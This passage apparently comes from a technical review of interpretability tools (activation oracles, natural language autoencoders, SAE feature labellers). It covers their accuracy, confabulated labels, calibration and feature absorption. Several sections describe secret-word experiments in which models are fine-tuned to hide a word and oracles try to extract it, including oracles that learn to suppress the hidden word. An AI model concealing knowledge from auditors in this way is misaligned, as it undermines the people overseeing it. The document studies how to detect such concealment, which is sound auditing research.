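Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the paper by building their own set of 100 invented people. They gave fine-tuned models a prompt containing only a person's name, then asked an activation oracle about the person's attributes. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The oracles found some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. Some of the errors may come from the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

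A task involving secret words provides better evidence. Researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a word without saying it, and the oracle must name the word. The word does not appear in the prompt, so an oracle that only rebuilt the prompt would give a wrong answer. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Gemma 2 9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used the model's internals.

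*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for NLAs. The researchers applied NLAs trained on four original models, unchanged, to twelve fine-tuned versions that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. If the text at those positions included the model's hints, an NLA could have recovered the hints and inferred the word from them, but activations from a neutral prompt rule this out.

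*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model to answer the question from that text. The question therefore can't influence the reconstruction, and a user can inspect the text used to answer it. But this doesn't address the concern that the result may contain nothing beyond the input.

### What the critique means for feature labels

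The criticism that a labeller may only be recovering the input text does not apply to SAE features, because a feature's decoder direction doesn't come from a particular text. For the same reason, there is no text-only baseline to run. The criticism applies fully when someone uses the same labeller on whole activations, as in the search for unspoken steps in two-hop questions.

A comparable baseline for features would use the information that is easiest to get from the vector. For example, it could have a language model write a label from the tokens that the vector promotes most, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, or it could copy the label of the nearest training feature. The trained labeller adds something only if its labels are better than these.

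If a feature represents something the target model learned in fine-tuning but the labeller never learned, the labeller can only describe it using concepts it has learned. This risk is lowest when the labeller is the target model itself with a small adapter, because the two have the same knowledge. It is higher when the labeller comes from another model family or was trained before the target was fine-tuned. A good test is to fine-tune the target on an invented fact, find a feature that becomes active on that fact, and check whether the labeller describes the feature correctly.

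### Labels that identify a feature without describing it

A description can identify an activation and still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. NLA training rewards any wording from which the right activation can be reconstructed.

For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The title was wrong, but it pointed the reconstructor towards Korea, history and official documents. A false detail that suggests the right topic can therefore improve the reconstruction more than a true but vague statement.

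*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) made their descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Training the descriptions to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations, instead of rebuilding one activation, reduced this increase and kept the gains in usefulness. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduced the number of false claims, and tested NLAs on auditing tasks such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

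Feature labellers that learn from generated texts are open to the same objection, and SAEExplainer's label about film titles containing "Hates" is an example.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a label separately. For the label "film titles that include the word Hates", the claims are that the word matters and that it must be in a film title. Film titles without the word would test the first claim, and ordinary sentences with "hates" would test the second. If those sentences activate the feature as strongly as film titles with the word do, the label should not mention films.

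### Concepts that a labeller has learned to leave out

A labeller can also fail to report a concept that is clearly present in a vector. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that training can cause this. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained activation oracles on activations from these copies, expecting each oracle to specialise in its own target model.

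The opposite happened. The table shows results for target models that gave helpful hints and whose fine-tuning data was entirely about the game:

| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles had become worse mainly at detecting the word hidden by the model they were trained on. When a target model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

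The missing word was still present inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 identified it far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, which suggests that these layers had learned to keep it out of the answer. The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may partly be detecting which fine-tuned model the activations came from.

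A plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present in nearly all of the oracle's training activations but was almost never the right answer, so ignoring it would have lowered the training loss. The effect was much smaller for target models trained to refuse questions about the word. The study covers only one base model and five words.

Activation oracles answer questions about running text, while dictionary labellers describe one direction at a time, so the percentages don't carry over, though the mechanism might. If a pattern affects many training vectors but the teacher labels never mention it, a labeller may learn to ignore it. For instance, example-based labels rarely describe a feature's effect on the output, so labellers trained on them may learn to leave that effect out even when the vector contains it. The result applies more directly to retraining a labeller on a fine-tuned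 model in order to audit that model, where the original labeller may be the better choice.

The simplest test is to give the labeller vectors for known concepts. For example, a user looking for features related to deception can build topic vectors for deception and several similar subjects, then check whether the labeller identifies them correctly. If it doesn't, the absence of deception from a dictionary's labels is very weak evidence that the dictionary has no deception features.

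### Can a labeller tell when it is wrong?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often give wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty. A reliable measure of confidence would let users discard the least certain answers.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to measure confidence on the secret-word task, using oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Each oracle had to name 20 secret words. Each word was tested with 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question, which gave 6,000 samples per method. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

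The two main measures reported are calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which half are right, and 40 answers with 30% confidence, of which 12 are right. The first group is off by 40 percentage points and the second by none, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

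The table gives the range over the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" among five fixed replies | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
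| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number was useless. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the larger Qwen oracle reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about the secret word "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one, while agreement among samples gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

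In forced choice, the researchers calculate the probability that the oracle assigns to each of the 20 words and take the most probable word as its answer. This improved both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates. When the oracles wrote freely, most wrong answers were generic terms outside the list of 20, such as "secret" or "password". Forced choice produced the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so the oracle often had information that its written answer left out.

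For free text, measuring agreement among samples was the most reliable method. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature. Bauer and colleagues also use agreement to filter out made-up answers, by keeping only the answers that recur often enough.

### Measuring confidence in a feature label

These figures come from a task with one-word answers, so they are not error rates for feature labels. Two of the methods could be adapted to such labels, though.

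A labeller can write several labels for a feature, using different injection strengths or random sampling, and a judge can count how many agree in meaning. For example, the trained adapter's labels for the event-handler feature agreed, while those from untrained injection did not. But a labeller that ignores the vector will also always produce labels that agree, so high agreement is a good sign only if the label differs from the one the labeller gives for the zero vector.

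Forced choice needs a list of candidates. For a feature, the list could include the existing label, the labeller's own suggestions and the labels of the most similar features. The candidates could then be compared by the probability the labeller assigns to each. That probability also depends on the label's length and how common its wording is, so the comparison should subtract the probability the labeller assigns to the same label when given a zero vector instead of the feature. Hernandez and colleagues made a similar correction in MILAN to avoid favouring common descriptions. It is an open question whether this method gives well-calibrated confidence for features.

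Users of SAE features can also test a label by running new texts through the target model and seeing whether the feature is active, which is not possible in the secret-word task. The results are better evidence than any measure of the labeller's confidence.

### Features that are poor units

Even a correct label is of limited use if its feature doesn't match anything the target model computes. A good score doesn't rule this out, because labels for SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score about as well as labels for SAEs trained on real networks.

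Heap and colleagues propose an additional measure, which shows whether a feature responds to a few particular tokens or to a broader pattern. They take the texts that activate a feature most and calculate the share $p_i$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $i$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A feature that is active only on "forever" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

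A low-entropy feature may reflect the input more than anything the model has computed, but it can still be useful, since the word "forever" may matter to the model. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input with random noise, entropy was consistently high and the labels did no better than chance.

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether SAEs find the right directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them at a time, with some directions much rarer than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 43%. Llama Scope's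 training follows that design, while Gemma Scope uses the learned thresholds of one of the three weaker types.

Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than this artificial data. But if a decoder direction mixes several concepts, a labeller may describe only the strongest one or combine them into one plausible phrase, as *SAEVerbalizer* did with exhaustion and deadlines.

### Features that miss cases they should cover

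A feature can also match a concept but stay inactive on some of its clearest examples. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates this problem, called feature absorption, with India and Asia. A text about India is also about Asia, so both features should be active. But SAE training favours having few active features, so the India feature can come to represent both ideas. The Asia feature then covers every Asian country except India.

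Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters. They train a linear probe to recognise words that start with S, for example, and find the SAE's main feature for that letter. Then they look for words that the probe recognises but the feature misses, and check whether another feature supplies the missing information. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature misses three of ten words and other features cover all three, so the absorption score is 30%.

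The label "words that start with S" would describe this feature well, and texts written to match it would nearly always activate the feature somewhere. But anyone who used the feature to find such words would miss three in ten of them. A labeller that receives only the decoder direction is unlikely to mention the exceptions, because they depend on the SAE's encoder and on which other features the SAE has learned.

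To find absorbed cases, a user can list obvious examples of the concept, including the most common ones, and check whether the feature activates on each. The most common examples are included because they are the most likely to have features of their own.

### Checking one label

The Goodfire feature for event handlers (41101) is a convenient example because Pepper and colleagues published several results for it. The label to check is "Event listener and callback function definitions in code".

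1. **Compare it with the label for the zero vector.** The Goodfire adapter's label for the zero vector is about an assistant offering options, not code, so the event-handler label probably comes from the feature's vector.
2. **Vary the strength.** The subject stays the same at moderate strengths, but at 5.5 the adapter trained on capitals described the preposition "on" or "at". This suggests a rival explanation, since event-handling code is full of names like "onclick" and the feature might simply respond to "on".
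3. **Write texts from the label and from unrelated ones.** Every text written from the label activates the feature, while almost none written from the unrelated labels about a mound of earth and a formal meeting do, so the feature isn't active on everything.
4. **Test near misses.** Useful texts include ordinary sentences with "on", code that contains "on" but handles no events, and event handlers that don't contain "on". If the feature responds to the handlers and not to the other texts, the label is right. If it responds to ordinary sentences with "on", the label is wrong despite its perfect hit rate.
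5. **Look for missing cases.** The user writes handlers for mouse clicks, key presses, timers and network replies in several programming languages. If the feature is silent on timers, another feature may have absorbed them, and the label should exclude them.
6. **Amplify the feature.** If the model then writes more event-handling code than it does with a random feature amplified to the same degree, the label also describes the feature's effect on the output.

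The published results cover the first three steps, which are enough to conclude that event-handling code activates the feature, but not that other code leaves it inactive. Treating the feature's inactivity as evidence that a program handles no events also requires steps 4 and 5, which take a few dozen short texts. Step 6 is necessary only for claims about how the feature affects the model's behavior.
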